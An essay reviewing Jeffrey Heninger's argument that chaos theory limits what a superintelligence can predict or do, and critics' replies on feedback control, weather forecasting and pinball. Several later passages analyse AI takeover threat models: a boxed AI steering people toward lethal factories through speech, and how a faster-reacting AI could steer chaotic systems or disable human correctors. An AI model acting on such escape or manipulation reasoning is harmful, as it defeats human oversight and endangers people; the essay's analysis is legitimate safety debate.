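# Criticisms of Jeffrey Heninger's chaos-based limits on superintelligence, and the replies

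## Heninger's argument that chaos limits any intelligence

In March and April 2023, the physicist Jeffrey Heninger published a series of essays at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI. He argued that chaos theory limits what any mind can predict, and therefore what a superintelligent AI could do. Aysja Johnson co-wrote the introductory essay. Readers on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, mostly accepted the physics but disputed that an AI would be unable to win because it couldn't predict chaotic systems.

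According to MATS's profile *Jeffrey Heninger*, Heninger has a background in plasma physics, turbulence and chaos theory, and worked on fusion power before moving to AI policy. The 2023 investigation consisted of a background report on chaos, two reference pages and three blog posts. Two of the posts make the argument. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through one example in detail, and *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) states the general case.

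They dispute the assumption that a superintelligence would have ample headroom above us at nearly everything. They define a superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability but still having to obey physical law. Headroom is the gap between human performance at a task and the best performance any intelligence could reach. The gap can be small because a task is easy, as with tic-tac-toe, which people already play almost perfectly. They are interested in the other case, where the gap is small because the task is so hard that no intelligence could ever be much good at it. The opposing view goes back to Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature, and for which nothing would be uncertain.

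### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A chaotic system is one in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially with time. Take two copies of such a system that start a tiny distance d₀ apart. After a time t the distance between them is roughly

d(t) ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which the copies separate. Exponential growth is not enough on its own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) points out. A rule that multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step also drives neighbours apart, but the numbers just run off towards infinity and nothing chaotic happens. A chaotic system keeps stretching small differences while folding the results back into a bounded region.

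The Lyapunov time is the time a chaotic system takes to multiply a small uncertainty by a fixed factor, by convention e, or about 2.7. It is about five million years for the Solar System and 36 days for the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion. The prediction horizon is the time, or number of steps, after which a forecast of a system's exact state is no longer useful. If D is the largest error a forecaster can put up with, then

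horizon ≈ Lyapunov time × ln(D / d₀)

Most of the argument depends on that logarithm. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 2.3 Lyapunov times, and each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount.

The prediction horizon applies to a chaotic system's exact state. Heninger and Johnson accept that the system's statistics are often predictable even when its path is not, which is why one can describe a city's climate without knowing next month's weather. They add that some chaotic systems are harder to predict because their statistics also change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

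### Twelve bounces

Heninger simplifies a pinball table to three discs at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The board is flat and frictionless, the ball moves at constant speed, and it leaves each disc at the angle at which it arrived. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing among the discs for as long as possible. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between neighbouring discs is 5 cm.

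Suppose the ball approaches a disc along a line that passes the centre at a distance b. It strikes the disc at an angle θ from the head-on point, where b = R sin θ. Now shift the approach line sideways by a tiny amount db₀. The point of impact moves around the disc by an angle dθ = db₀ / (R cos θ), and because a bounce doubles the difference, the two outgoing paths diverge by 2dθ. They travel at least a distance L before the next disc, so they arrive there at least 2L·dθ apart:

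db₁ ≥ 2L · db₀ / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) · db₀ = 5 · db₀

The cosine is never more than 1, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce, and more if the hit is glancing. The calculation also favours the player by assuming perfect knowledge of the ball's velocity. After N bounces the error has grown by a factor of at least 5^N. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, therefore grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so if one of the two paths hits the next disc dead centre, the other misses it.

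Making the launch ten million times more accurate, from a millimetre to the width of one atom, adds only ten bounces to the horizon. With a tolerable error of 2 cm, the horizon is 1.9 bounces for a launch accurate to 1 mm, 6.2 for one accurate to a micrometre, and 11.9 for one accurate to an atom.

Heninger concludes that a superintelligence with better cameras and finer machining might predict a pinball's position after eight bounces better than we can, but would soon reach the same limit. The essay also reasons that a real table must be even harder to predict because it is more complicated. This doesn't necessarily follow, because friction and flippers can erase differences in the ball's motion as well as amplify them, and professional players take advantage of this.

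### Does quantum mechanics stop at the atom?

Heninger argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the diameter of an atom. If the position were known more precisely, he argues, the velocity would become so uncertain that the forecast would fail after a similar number of bounces. This limit would be about right for an electron, but it is wrong by a factor of several million for a pinball.

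The uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the uncertainty in position multiplied by the uncertainty in momentum, which is mass times velocity. If the centre of an 80 g steel ball is confined to within 10⁻¹⁰ m, the minimum uncertainty in its velocity is only about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ m/s. At 1 m/s the ball crosses the 5 cm gap in a twentieth of a second, so this uncertainty adds about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ m of sideways drift, which is negligible compared with the size of an atom.

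Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated the smallest error that quantum uncertainty allows for colliding balls. A quantum spread *a* in a ball's position causes an error of about *a* directly, plus a drift of ħ*l*/(2*amv*) on the way to the next collision, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, *l* the distance travelled, *m* the mass and *v* the speed. Reducing *a* makes the first term smaller but the second larger. The total error is smallest when the two are equal, at *a* = √(ħ*l*/2*mv*), and is then 2√2 times *a*. They found that quantum uncertainty dominates after 8 collisions in a game of billiards and after 25 in a bumper-car ride.

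They did not do the sum for pinball. Putting an 80 g ball, a 5 cm gap and a speed of 1 m/s into their formula gives a smallest possible error of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, roughly a hundredth of the width of a proton. At a factor of five per bounce, that error reaches 2 cm after 21.6 bounces. The in-principle horizon on the idealised table is therefore about 22 bounces rather than 12. (The formula that Albrecht and Phillips use for error growth also keeps the original separation between the paths, which makes the factor six and brings the figure down to between 19 and 20.)

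Twelve may still be too high for any table that someone could build. The atoms in real discs jostle with heat, and Heninger mentions machining and launching errors much larger than an atom. But those are engineering limits, and the essay claims a limit that holds for "arbitrarily good manufacturing & launch systems".

The correction changes the length of the horizon but leaves it finite. Any starting error above zero reaches 2 cm after a finite number of fivefold increases, and that number is never very large. Even if the player could reduce the error to the Planck length, around 10⁻³⁵ m, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space to break down, the horizon would be about 47 bounces. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) similarly calculates that for billiard balls, whose errors grow faster per collision, a Planck-length error becomes complete uncertainty after only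 16 collisions.

Treating the ball as a quantum object from the start does not make its position predictable either. In an appendix, Heninger argues that the ball's wave packet widens at the same exponential rate as the classical error until it covers the whole table. Where the ball is then found depends on quantum chance, so more computation cannot predict it.

### From pinball to superintelligence

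Heninger and Johnson do not number their premises, but together the two essays amount to this:

1. Some systems have a prediction horizon that no intelligence can pass.
2. Without prediction, one cannot plan to perform consistently well.
3. Some of what matters in dealing with humans depends on such systems.

Therefore there are skill ceilings that bind even a superintelligence.

Premise 2 closely follows Heninger's own wording. He writes that if you cannot predict what will happen, "you cannot plan a strategy that allows ...". He does not address here the possibility of steering the system as it goes along. Heninger and Johnson are more tentative about premise 3. They think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, and they suggest that this would make people harder to manipulate.

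The conclusion is also narrower than the titles might suggest. The two authors say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to outperform humans, and that intelligence does not become useless in the presence of chaos. They claim only that some limits on performance exist and that a few are low.

### Is there a horizon that no intelligence can pass?

Critics tend to grant premise 1. The LessWrong essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* rejects Heninger's conclusion, but it begins by conceding that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do. It cites both the factor of five and a two-week limit on weather forecasts.

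One commenter on LessWrong objected that "chaotic" describes the relationship between a phenomenon and its observer, so a mind with much better instruments might not find the same system chaotic. Another commenter replied that chaos is not randomness, and that even in a deterministic universe, a reasoner who knows the laws perfectly but the starting state imperfectly will soon make predictions that no longer match reality.

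The reply is correct, as the horizon formula shows. The exponent λ is a property of the system and doesn't depend on the observer. The observer affects the horizon only through the starting error d₀, which enters logarithmically and cannot be zero for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the confusion here to people who equate determinism with predictability. A system can have exactly one possible future and still be unpredictable to anyone who is slightly wrong about its present state.

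But the objection raises a fair question about how close present forecasters are to the limit. *Large-scale statistical forecasting models reassess the unpredictability of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems, each defined by a small set of known equations. The best methods, large neural networks with no physics built in, stayed accurate for 14 Lyapunov times on average, and one of them followed the Mackey–Glass equation for about 22. Entrants in a 1991 forecasting competition were aiming for about one.

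Forecasting 14 Lyapunov times ahead is about what the horizon formula allows. Over that time an error grows by a factor of e¹⁴, or 1.2 million, so a model that is right to better than one part in a million can get that far. The test data came from simulations, which supply that sort of precision, unlike thermometers. Gilpin also found that the forecasts' success depended only weakly on a system's Lyapunov exponent, which suggests that model quality limited the forecasts more than chaos did. Human forecasters in 1991 were far below the limit set by chaos, and some room for improvement remains.

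*How chaotic is chaos?*, a blog post about exaggerated claims in this area, shows how numerical precision limits prediction in the Lorenz system, three equations that crudely model convection. With ordinary 64-bit numbers, a computer can follow the correct solution until about t = 35. Reaching t = 60 requires an accuracy of about 10⁻³² at every step, which is the limit of 128-bit arithmetic, so doubling the number of digits slightly less than doubles how long the computer can follow the solution. The post also identifies several machine-learning papers that tested their forecasts over periods too short for the errors to grow.

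The post's conclusion that chaotic systems cannot be forecast is too strong. In the same post, a standard solver on default settings tracks the true path until about t = 20, or about 18 Lyapunov times. The neural networks' forecasts lasted 14 Lyapunov times, well within that range.

### The weather

Weather is the best-known chaotic system, and how far ahead it can be predicted is now in dispute. Heninger and Johnson say forecasts are useful for about 10 days, after which simulations do worse than a guess based on historical climate records. Meteorologists usually give two weeks as the intrinsic limit.

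There is reason to expect a harder limit on predicting the atmosphere than on predicting pinball. In pinball, each extra digit of precision lets a player predict the same number of additional bounces, so a player with endless digits could predict the bounces indefinitely. The atmosphere has motion on many scales at once, and errors in the smallest motions grow fastest before spreading to the larger ones. Each extra digit then extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the total gain has an upper bound. Specialists call this the "real" butterfly effect. If the atmosphere has it, no improvement in measurement can extend forecasts past that bound, even without the limits imposed by quantum mechanics.

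Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week figure using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error. They then made those changes and ran it again, gradually lengthening the forecast. For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 percent. In 61 cases fitted over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some detectable skill lasted 33.

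They fitted the starting conditions with hindsight. The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for about a month from some starting states, but finding such a state requires already knowing that month's weather. They say that finding one in real time remains an open problem.

It is also unclear whether the adjusted states are closer to the truth or merely compensate for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim fed them to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model with a different design, the four-day forecast error fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast.

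In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting conditions fixed and instead fitted a small correction to GraphCast itself for each ten-day period. Over 36 starting dates, this reduced the forecast error by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent for adjusting the starting conditions. If correcting the model works about as well as adjusting the starting conditions, the improvement from adjusting them is weak evidence that errors in them caused the forecast error.

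In another run, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved the Pangu-Weather forecast. Under that rule, the adjusted starting conditions alone cut GraphCast's error by 31 percent, compared with 79 percent without the rule. Adding the fitted correction to the model brought the reduction back up to 75 percent. They had read the 30-day result as a sign that weather prediction has a longer intrinsic limit, but now write that possible overfitting "raises uncertainty" about that interpretation.

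These models also fail to reproduce the fastest error growth. GraphCast is chaotic, since small errors in it double about once a day, but very small errors do not grow explosively at first. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same problem in four recent models that produce probabilistic forecasts. Vonich and Hakim suggested that the models might be right, and that small-scale errors in the real atmosphere may have little effect on large-scale weather.

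Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give a less exciting explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, which is that the training data leave out the small, fast motions. They tested this on a toy atmosphere whose equations they knew. A network trained on only the large, slow variables had an error growth rate about one-eighth of the true system's. A network trained on all the variables reproduced the true rate fairly well but forecast the large scales much worse. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time was skilful for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time had much faster error growth, closer to the butterfly effect, and was skilful for 2.0 days.

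That is good evidence that slow error growth in such a model can come from its training data, in which case it reveals little about the atmosphere's own limit. It doesn't prove that the limit is two weeks, and the limit for large-scale weather may well be longer. But premise 1 requires only that some limit exists, and even the forecasts that Vonich and Hakim fitted using the weather that actually occurred were no better than ordinary ones by about day 37.

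## Whether an unpredictable system can still be controlled

Heninger's pinball player launches the ball once and never touches it again. The limit of 12 bounces depends on that, and so does premise 2, which holds that one cannot plan to perform consistently well without prediction. People who deal with unstable systems usually use feedback control instead, measuring the system repeatedly and correcting each deviation while it is still small.

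The pseudonymous writer gwern made the fullest version of this objection in a comment under Heninger's pinball post. He argued that a limit on skill does not follow from unpredictability, because the idealised table has no player. He also asked what would change if the prediction horizon were 13, 120 or 1,200 bounces. If Heninger would draw the same conclusion from any of those numbers, gwern argued, the calculation is irrelevant to that conclusion.

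### Pinball with corrections

Neither gwern nor Heninger worked out what happens to a ball that someone keeps correcting, but Heninger's numbers are enough to do it. Keep the same table, on which the error grows fivefold at each bounce. Now give the player a camera that locates the ball to within 0.1 mm, and some way of nudging it, such as a magnet under the board. Each nudge returns the ball to its planned path, except for the 0.1 mm that the camera cannot resolve. After k more bounces the error is

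0.1 mm × 5^k

If an error of 0.1 mm in the ball's position grows fivefold with each bounce, it reaches 1.25 cm after three bounces, which is less than a disc's 2 cm radius. If the player nudges the ball after every three bounces, the error drops back to 0.1 mm each time and never exceeds 1.25 cm, however long the game goes on. If the player waits for a fourth bounce, the error reaches 6.25 cm and the ball can miss the disc.

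Heninger's single launch, accurate to the width of an atom, lasted 12 bounces. This camera is a million times less precise, but it lets the player keep the ball in play indefinitely by nudging once every three bounces. At 1 m/s, three bounces take 0.15 seconds, so the player has to nudge about seven times a second.

For a starting error of 0.1 mm and a tolerable error of 2 cm, the horizon formula still gives ln 200 / ln 5, or 3.3 bounces. The game lasts that long without corrections, and a player who wants to keep it going has to make the next nudge before then. So gwern is right that the horizon doesn't limit the score, but it does determine how fast the player has to react.

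These figures are too favorable to the player for the same reasons that Heninger's are, and the 0.1 mm also has to include any error in the nudge itself. With the sixfold growth in Albrecht and Phillips's formula, the error after three bounces would be 2.2 cm, so the player would need to nudge at every second bounce instead. A player who nudged at every bounce could cope with errors that grew almost 200-fold per bounce.

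### Speed, prediction and force

gwern argued that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. For example, a controller that reacts very quickly can succeed with poor predictions and weak interventions.

On the pinball table, a player who waits three bounces has to undo a 1.25 cm error over a 5 cm gap, which means turning the ball by about 14 degrees. A player who nudges the ball at every bounce has to undo only half a millimetre, which takes a turn of about half a degree. A camera ten times as accurate would let the player wait four bounces instead of three. Acting sooner helps more than measuring more accurately, because the force required grows exponentially with the delay, while extra accuracy extends the time available only logarithmically.

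One of gwern's examples is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds fusion fuel in place with magnetic fields. The plasma inside is extremely chaotic and would dissipate within milliseconds if left alone. Control systems hold it anyway, and gwern points out that they are fast rather than clever. The example is a good one, but engineers control only the few quantities they need, the position and shape of the plasma as a whole. The rest remains chaotic, and turbulence inside the plasma continues to leak heat.

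Kapitza's pendulum needs even less intelligence. It is a rigid pendulum whose pivot vibrates rapidly up and down, and it will stand upright on that pivot with nothing holding it. The vibration alternately topples the rod and pushes it back, and the rod leans slightly further during the half of each cycle that pushes it back, so on average the restoring push wins. For a weight on a light rod of length l, the upright position is stable when

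(aω)² > 2gl

where a is the amplitude of the vibration, ω its angular frequency and g the acceleration due to gravity. A 20 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm either side of centre needs about 32 vibrations a second. Strictly speaking this isn't feedback control, because nobody measures anything. The vibration changes the system so that upright is no longer an unstable position. A simple pendulum balanced on its end is unstable rather than chaotic, but *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes the same point with the double pendulum, which is chaotic and which fast vibration can also hold upright.

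He also mentions the Ishikawa laboratory's very fast robots. One of them wins at rock-paper-scissors by watching the opponent's hand through a high-speed camera and reacting to it, so it doesn't need to predict what the opponent will choose.

Gwern cites an economic model from *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021), in which short-range forecasts can matter much more than long-range ones, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. In the model, someone has to keep adapting to a changing world. In every period she receives forecasts of all future periods, with an accuracy that depends on how far ahead they look, and she can change course at a cost. Large, sudden changes cost disproportionately more than gradual ones, which ought to favour long-range forecasts, but she gets better forecasts of the distant future as it approaches.

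This result supports gwern against premise 2 as Heninger worded it, but it isn't about controlling chaos, because the person in the model adapts to the world and never steers it. The result also requires that she can adjust. The American Economic Association's summary, *How valuable are long-run predictions?* (2021), contrasts her with a farmer who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the weather turns out badly. Heninger's pinball player can't adjust either.

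### Steering with very small pushes

Gwern's boldest claim is that chaos makes a system easier to control. Sensitivity to small differences ruins forecasts, but it also means that a small, well-chosen push has a large effect later. If the flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, another flap somewhere could stop one. He adds that a system so sensitive at the crossings between one pattern of motion and another must be very insensitive elsewhere, so a controller can concentrate on avoiding the crossings. This is true of only some chaotic systems. On Heninger's pinball table, the error grows at every bounce, so the player never gets a period when small differences don't matter.

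Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke turned the first of these ideas into a working method in 1990. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are loops that it would repeat forever if it were exactly on one of them. In practice the slightest error carries it away. The method keeps it on a chosen loop as follows:

1. Take a slice through the system's range of motion and record where its path crosses the slice on each circuit. A loop that closes after one circuit crosses at the same point every time.
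2. Choose a loop, and measure how fast the system moves away from that point and how the next crossing shifts when some adjustable setting, such as a voltage, changes slightly.
3. Wait. A chaotic path wanders over its whole range and will eventually pass close to the chosen point by itself.
4. When it does, change the setting just enough to bring the next crossing back towards the point, and repeat this once per circuit.

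In the simplest case, let xₙ be the distance from the chosen point at the nth crossing, a the factor by which that distance grows in one circuit, pₙ the change in the setting, and g the amount by which one unit of change moves the next crossing. Then

xₙ₊₁ ≈ a·xₙ + g·pₙ

and the controller chooses pₙ = −a·xₙ/g, which makes the right-hand side zero. With more dimensions, it aims for a direction along which the system approaches the loop unaided. The lecture chapter *Controlling Chaos* adds that the operator can select loops of different periods simply by changing the small adjustments.

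If the largest permitted change is p_max, the method works only once the system is within g·p_max/|a| of the chosen point. Halving p_max halves this window, so the controller has to wait longer for the system to enter it and then measure more precisely. Random disturbances must also be small compared with the window, or they will move the system out of it again.

In recent simulations, small pushes have given considerable control over chaotic systems. In *Targeted Adaptive Chaos Control of Regimes and Eddy Strength* (2025), Liu, Huang and Lall worked with the Lorenz system, whose path switches unpredictably between two wing-shaped regions, and tried to keep it on one wing. Their controller monitored the system's instability and acted only when it passed a threshold. It then looked for the smallest set of nudges that would keep the path within bounds, typically planning ten steps ahead. To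 imitate the gap between a model and reality, they added random noise to 50 forecasts and picked one at random as the actual outcome.

The system stayed on its wing for all 2,000 steps of the run, and the controller intervened at 201 of them. The run lasted about 18 Lyapunov times, while a ten-step plan covers about a tenth of one. The energy of the nudges was almost always below 0.03 percent of the system's total. Because energy is proportional to the square of size, this still allows nudges nearly 2 percent as large as the system's state. When Liu and his coauthors started the system near the boundary between the wings, it was much harder to keep on one wing, and the energy of the early nudges was more than 0.5 percent of the total. Waiting longer before intervening required fewer nudges but more energy overall, as gwern's trade-off predicts.

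Other controllers have worked under tighter limits. *A New Route to Chaos through the Geometric Composition of Non-Normal Amplification* (2026) reports that adjustments no larger than 10⁻⁴ controlled a strongly chaotic system in all 49 runs from different starting points, though this doesn't prove they would work from every starting point. *Chaos and Parrondo's paradox* (2026) describes a controller for the Lorenz system that could only leave one parameter alone or raise it by 1 percent. A permanent increase would keep the system chaotic or make it more so, but the controller learned to switch the increase on and off to produce a stable repeating orbit.

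All of these are simulations of systems with a few variables, but the approach also works on hardware. In *Controlling chaos using edge computing hardware*, Kent, Barbosa and Gauthier steered a chaotic electronic circuit with a cheap reprogrammable chip. Their main difficulties were programming the chip and shortening the delay between measuring the circuit and nudging it, because errors grow exponentially during the delay.

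Few specialised methods for controlling chaos seem to have left the laboratory. In the LessWrong thread under *Applications of chaos*, a commenter called chaos control "another non-application". That may be fair to the specialised methods, but ordinary feedback control is widely used. As a commenter on Van Nostrand and Altair's *Quick look applications of chaos theory* argued, fast feedback can keep a system from ever entering its chaotic region, and an engineer who does this doesn't need a special method for chaos.

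### Can control go further than prediction?

Readers of Heninger and Johnson's introductory essay argued about how far chaos limits control. One commenter proposed calling chaotic systems "steerable systems", because someone who knows the dynamics and the current state can steer them with "arbitrarily weak influence". The reply was that someone who knew those things precisely could predict the system anyway, and that an agent cannot control a system beyond its ability to predict it. A defender of steering answered that the knowledge need not be perfect. The defender argued that finite precision allows prediction only up to a finite horizon when no one steers the system, but that with even a tiny influence, some finite level of precision is enough to largely control it as far into the future as one likes.

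The argument that an unpredictable system can still be steered is the stronger one, though the reply to it is partly right. The pinball player with the camera can never predict more than 3.3 bounces ahead without intervening, but can still keep the ball in play forever, because control requires only a prediction that stays accurate enough until the next correction.

Control theory has an exact version of the "no free lunch" point, called the data-rate theorem. To hold an unstable system near a target, a controller must receive new information at least as fast as the instability destroys it. If an error grows fivefold per bounce, the controller needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce. With less, it will lose control of the ball, no matter how intelligent it is. So a LessWrong reviewer of the pinball post went too far in writing that the difficulty of predicting something is "unrelated"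 to the difficulty of controlling it. A more chaotic system is harder to control, in that the controller needs more information per second. Kapitza's pendulum avoids this requirement only because the vibration removes the instability.

The pushes can be "arbitrarily weak" if the system has no noise and the controller has enough time and a good enough measurement. In a noisy system, holding an exact path requires pushes strong enough to cancel whatever the noise has grown into since the last correction. Weaker pushes can be enough if the controller doesn't need an exact path. *From Basins to safe sets* (2026) describes a technique called partial control, which keeps a system inside a chosen region using interventions weaker than the disturbances acting on it.

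Another commenter accepted steering, but only with ongoing intervention: a controller that loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. This is correct, and it rescues a version of Heninger's argument. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), a page by Heninger and Johnson, describes a kind of story they had heard about an AI locked in a box. The AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, and a chain of events too subtle for any human to follow ends with factories that can kill everyone. They call this ridiculous, because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on something chaotic. If the AI speaks once and then has no further contact, they are right. If it can watch what happens and speak again, the chain no longer has to be predictable from end to end. (They add that this story isn't a crux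 for many people.)

A commenter in the same thread argued that opponents acting on the system with tighter feedback loops can cancel an intruder's pushes with much less intelligence than the intruder needed to plan them. On the pinball table, a rival who nudges at every bounce would correct a push from a player who nudges at every third bounce as if it were any other error. The commenter acknowledged two ways the intruder could overcome this: disabling the rival, or planting something in the system that repairs itself and keeps steering locally. However, the advantage goes to whoever reacts faster, and there is no reason to expect humans to react faster than a machine.

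### Heninger and Johnson's own condition

Heninger and Johnson had already granted much of this in *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023), published on 31 March 2023, a week before the introductory essay. The paper allows that an unpredictable system may still be controllable, but the controller must be able to supply a signal "of the same sort" as any source of uncertainty that the chaos amplifies. It must also do so faster than the Lyapunov time, correcting the path before the divergence becomes too large.

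The companion page on AI safety arguments also concedes that an AI could outplay a human at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board, and that chaos makes such games more about reacting to new information than about planning. It lists the possibility of controlling chaos as one reason the headroom argument might be weaker than it first appears. These concessions are hard to reconcile with premise 2 as the pinball post states it. They would be consistent with the narrower claim that chaos prevents consistently good performance where no one can make corrections in time.

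If anything, their condition is too strict. In the Lorenz simulations that used only a 1 percent rise in one parameter, the control signal was a different kind of change from the small differences that the system amplifies. A controller has to influence the direction in which errors grow, but it doesn't have to act by the same route that the errors came in. The speed requirement is also too strict for a controller with good instruments, because corrections only have to come within the prediction horizon. On the pinball table, the Lyapunov time is 0.62 bounces, so a player who nudges every three bounces waits almost five Lyapunov times and still keeps control.

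With those amendments, a system is controllable if someone can push it in the right direction, measure it well enough, and do both before the horizon. A chaotic circuit meets these conditions, as does the idealised pinball table once the player has a magnet. The overall position of a tokamak plasma is also controllable, but the turbulence inside it isn't. Convection in the Earth's mantle can't be controlled because nobody has a way of pushing the mantle, although a controller would have plenty of time. Heninger and Johnson think the Lyapunov time of this convection is unlikely to be less than 100,000 years. They argue that parts of the brain can't be controlled for a different reason, because the uncertainty may come from individual atoms that no outside signal can reach.

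Weather is the hardest case to classify. Heninger and Johnson call it partly controllable, by seeding clouds for example, provided that the controller adjusts the inputs daily as the uncertainties grow. Daily adjustment is about right for large weather systems but too slow for the smallest motions in the atmosphere, which are also very numerous. In the Lorenz simulation, the controller could measure and push all three variables directly, whereas a weather controller would have only a few aircraft to influence an atmosphere with millions of uncertain quantities. Liu and his coauthors propose a method called "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", which they hope might one day redirect real storms with small, repeated nudges, but they have so far tried it only on two toy models with three variables each.

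## Whether success depends on the unpredictable parts of the world

An unpredictable system limits an agent only if the agent's success depends on that system. Heninger and Johnson claim in premise 3 that some of what matters in dealing with humans depends on such systems. Many of their critics reply that, in the wider world, a capable agent can usually avoid depending on unpredictable systems.

### How professionals play pinball

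Heninger explains in the conclusion of his essay how good pinball players keep the ball in play far longer than 12 bounces. They avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic. They catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it up a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns it to the flippers. In a footnote, he calls the result "a pretty boring game" and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

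gwern thought this refuted the essay. Heninger had set out to show that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence, and had then described humans whose scores have almost no ceiling. In many games, gwern wrote, the real limit has nothing to do with chaos. It might be the largest number the machine can store, or the player's need for sleep. He claimed elsewhere that professionals can go for days without losing a ball.

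gwern also accused Heninger of burying the passage in an off-site footnote that LessWrong readers wouldn't see. He was wrong about that. In 2024 another LessWrong user looked through archived copies of the post, found no major edits, and pointed out that the passage about professionals is in the conclusion. The footnote contains only the remark about boring games and extra balls.

A later LessWrong reviewer agreed with gwern on the substance. The reviewer accepted the mathematics, given its assumptions, but rejected the post's inference from it about what an intelligence could do, citing the professionals as a counterexample. The reviewer voted −4 on the post and said the vote would have been −9 if the mathematics had not been correct.

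A user called centaur, in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball (Jeffrey Heninger, 2023)*, shared the essay on a pinball forum. One reply said that bumpers were originally meant to randomise the ball's path, but became "a red herring to lure novices into" after the flipper was invented. Heninger's three discs sit where a real table often has its bumpers, so he calculated the prediction horizon for a part of the table that good players avoid.

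Professional pinball players refute premise 2 as Heninger worded it, at least for the whole game, because they plan well enough to win consistently even though they can't predict a ball that gets in among the bumpers. They don't refute his result for the idealised table, where the only goal is to keep the ball among the discs and there is no ramp to aim for. How much chaos limits a player therefore depends on whether the player can reach the goal without predicting the chaotic motion.

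gwern's most extreme example has an agent choosing between two actions. One leads to an environment so chaotic that nobody could predict even its next step, and the other earns the highest possible reward. The agent learns to take the reward every time and never needs to know anything about the chaotic environment. The example is rigged, of course, since nothing guarantees that a real goal comes with a safe route.

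He also cited Hilton and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the amount of practice an AI system needs to learn a task is the sum of two parts. One is inherent to the task, and the other grows in proportion to how far ahead the system has to look. gwern suggested that the look-ahead part is small in pinball. The flippers and scoring rules are hard to master, but a player who has mastered them rarely needs to care where the ball would be 100 steps later.

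gwern's *Hacking Pinball High Scores* (2025) lists many ways to convince someone else that you hold a pinball record, such as paying a professional to play for you, bribing the machine's owner, or finding an obscure machine in a museum on which nobody has set a good score. None of these requires predicting the ball's bounces. But most of them are ways to get credit for a high score without earning it, so they aren't evidence about how well anyone can play pinball. They are relevant to AI because a real takeover attempt would have no referee to enforce fair play.

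### Trebuchets

The dispute about the footnote took place in the comments on a 2024 LessWrong post by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, which asked what chaos theory is good for. One commenter had told her it is mostly good for ruling things out. The commenter had written a program that evolved designs for trebuchets, a type of medieval catapult. The best design was very efficient, but it relied on precise timing after several swings of a double pendulum, so the commenter concluded that nobody could build it.

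The same commenter once moved a simulation of orbiting bodies from one type of processor to another, and checked the new version against the old by comparing them over less than one Lyapunov time. Comparing longer runs would have been useless, because tiny numerical differences would make the results diverge even if both programs were correct.

Van Nostrand liked this answer. In the same discussion, she said Heninger had told her that chaos theory changed science by moving people from asking for the solution to asking "what can I know, even if the solution is unknowable?"

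Gwern objected that her follow-up post about ruling things out repeated the pinball essay. He called it "proof-by-intimidation" and doubted that the claim was true of trebuchets in general, as opposed to cheap ones built for contests. He expected that several of the successes she had collected, perhaps all, would turn out to be sound proofs of irrelevant claims. Another commenter replied that noticing when a project is theoretically impossible, as with perpetual motion machines, has a huge upside.

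The commenter's examples support both sides. Chaos ruled out one trebuchet and one way of testing a program, which saved time, but it didn't rule out trebuchets or testing in general. The commenter had a working alternative for testing the program almost at once. A superintelligence could also use chaos theory to work out early which plans to drop.

The commenter also overreached at one point, by claiming that a trebuchet with a sling can have no exact formula because its motion can be chaotic. Asked for the theorem, the commenter went looking and found counterexamples. One is the rule that doubles a number and keeps only the fractional part. It is chaotic, and yet the value after n steps is simply the fractional part of 2ⁿ times the starting value. (The formula doesn't help a forecaster much, because every doubling uses up one binary digit of whatever the forecaster knew about the start.)

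### Would the limits matter to an Oracle?

A commenter on the introductory essay pointed out that humans cope with the weather both by forecasting it and by finding ways to handle whatever comes. "Intelligence is not about being a brain in a vat and predicting things," the commenter wrote, but about acting to make the outcomes one wants more likely.

Heninger replied that the comment seemed to mean that his restrictions are more relevant to an Oracle (an AI that only answers questions and does not act in the world) than to other kinds of AI. He didn't say whether he agreed.

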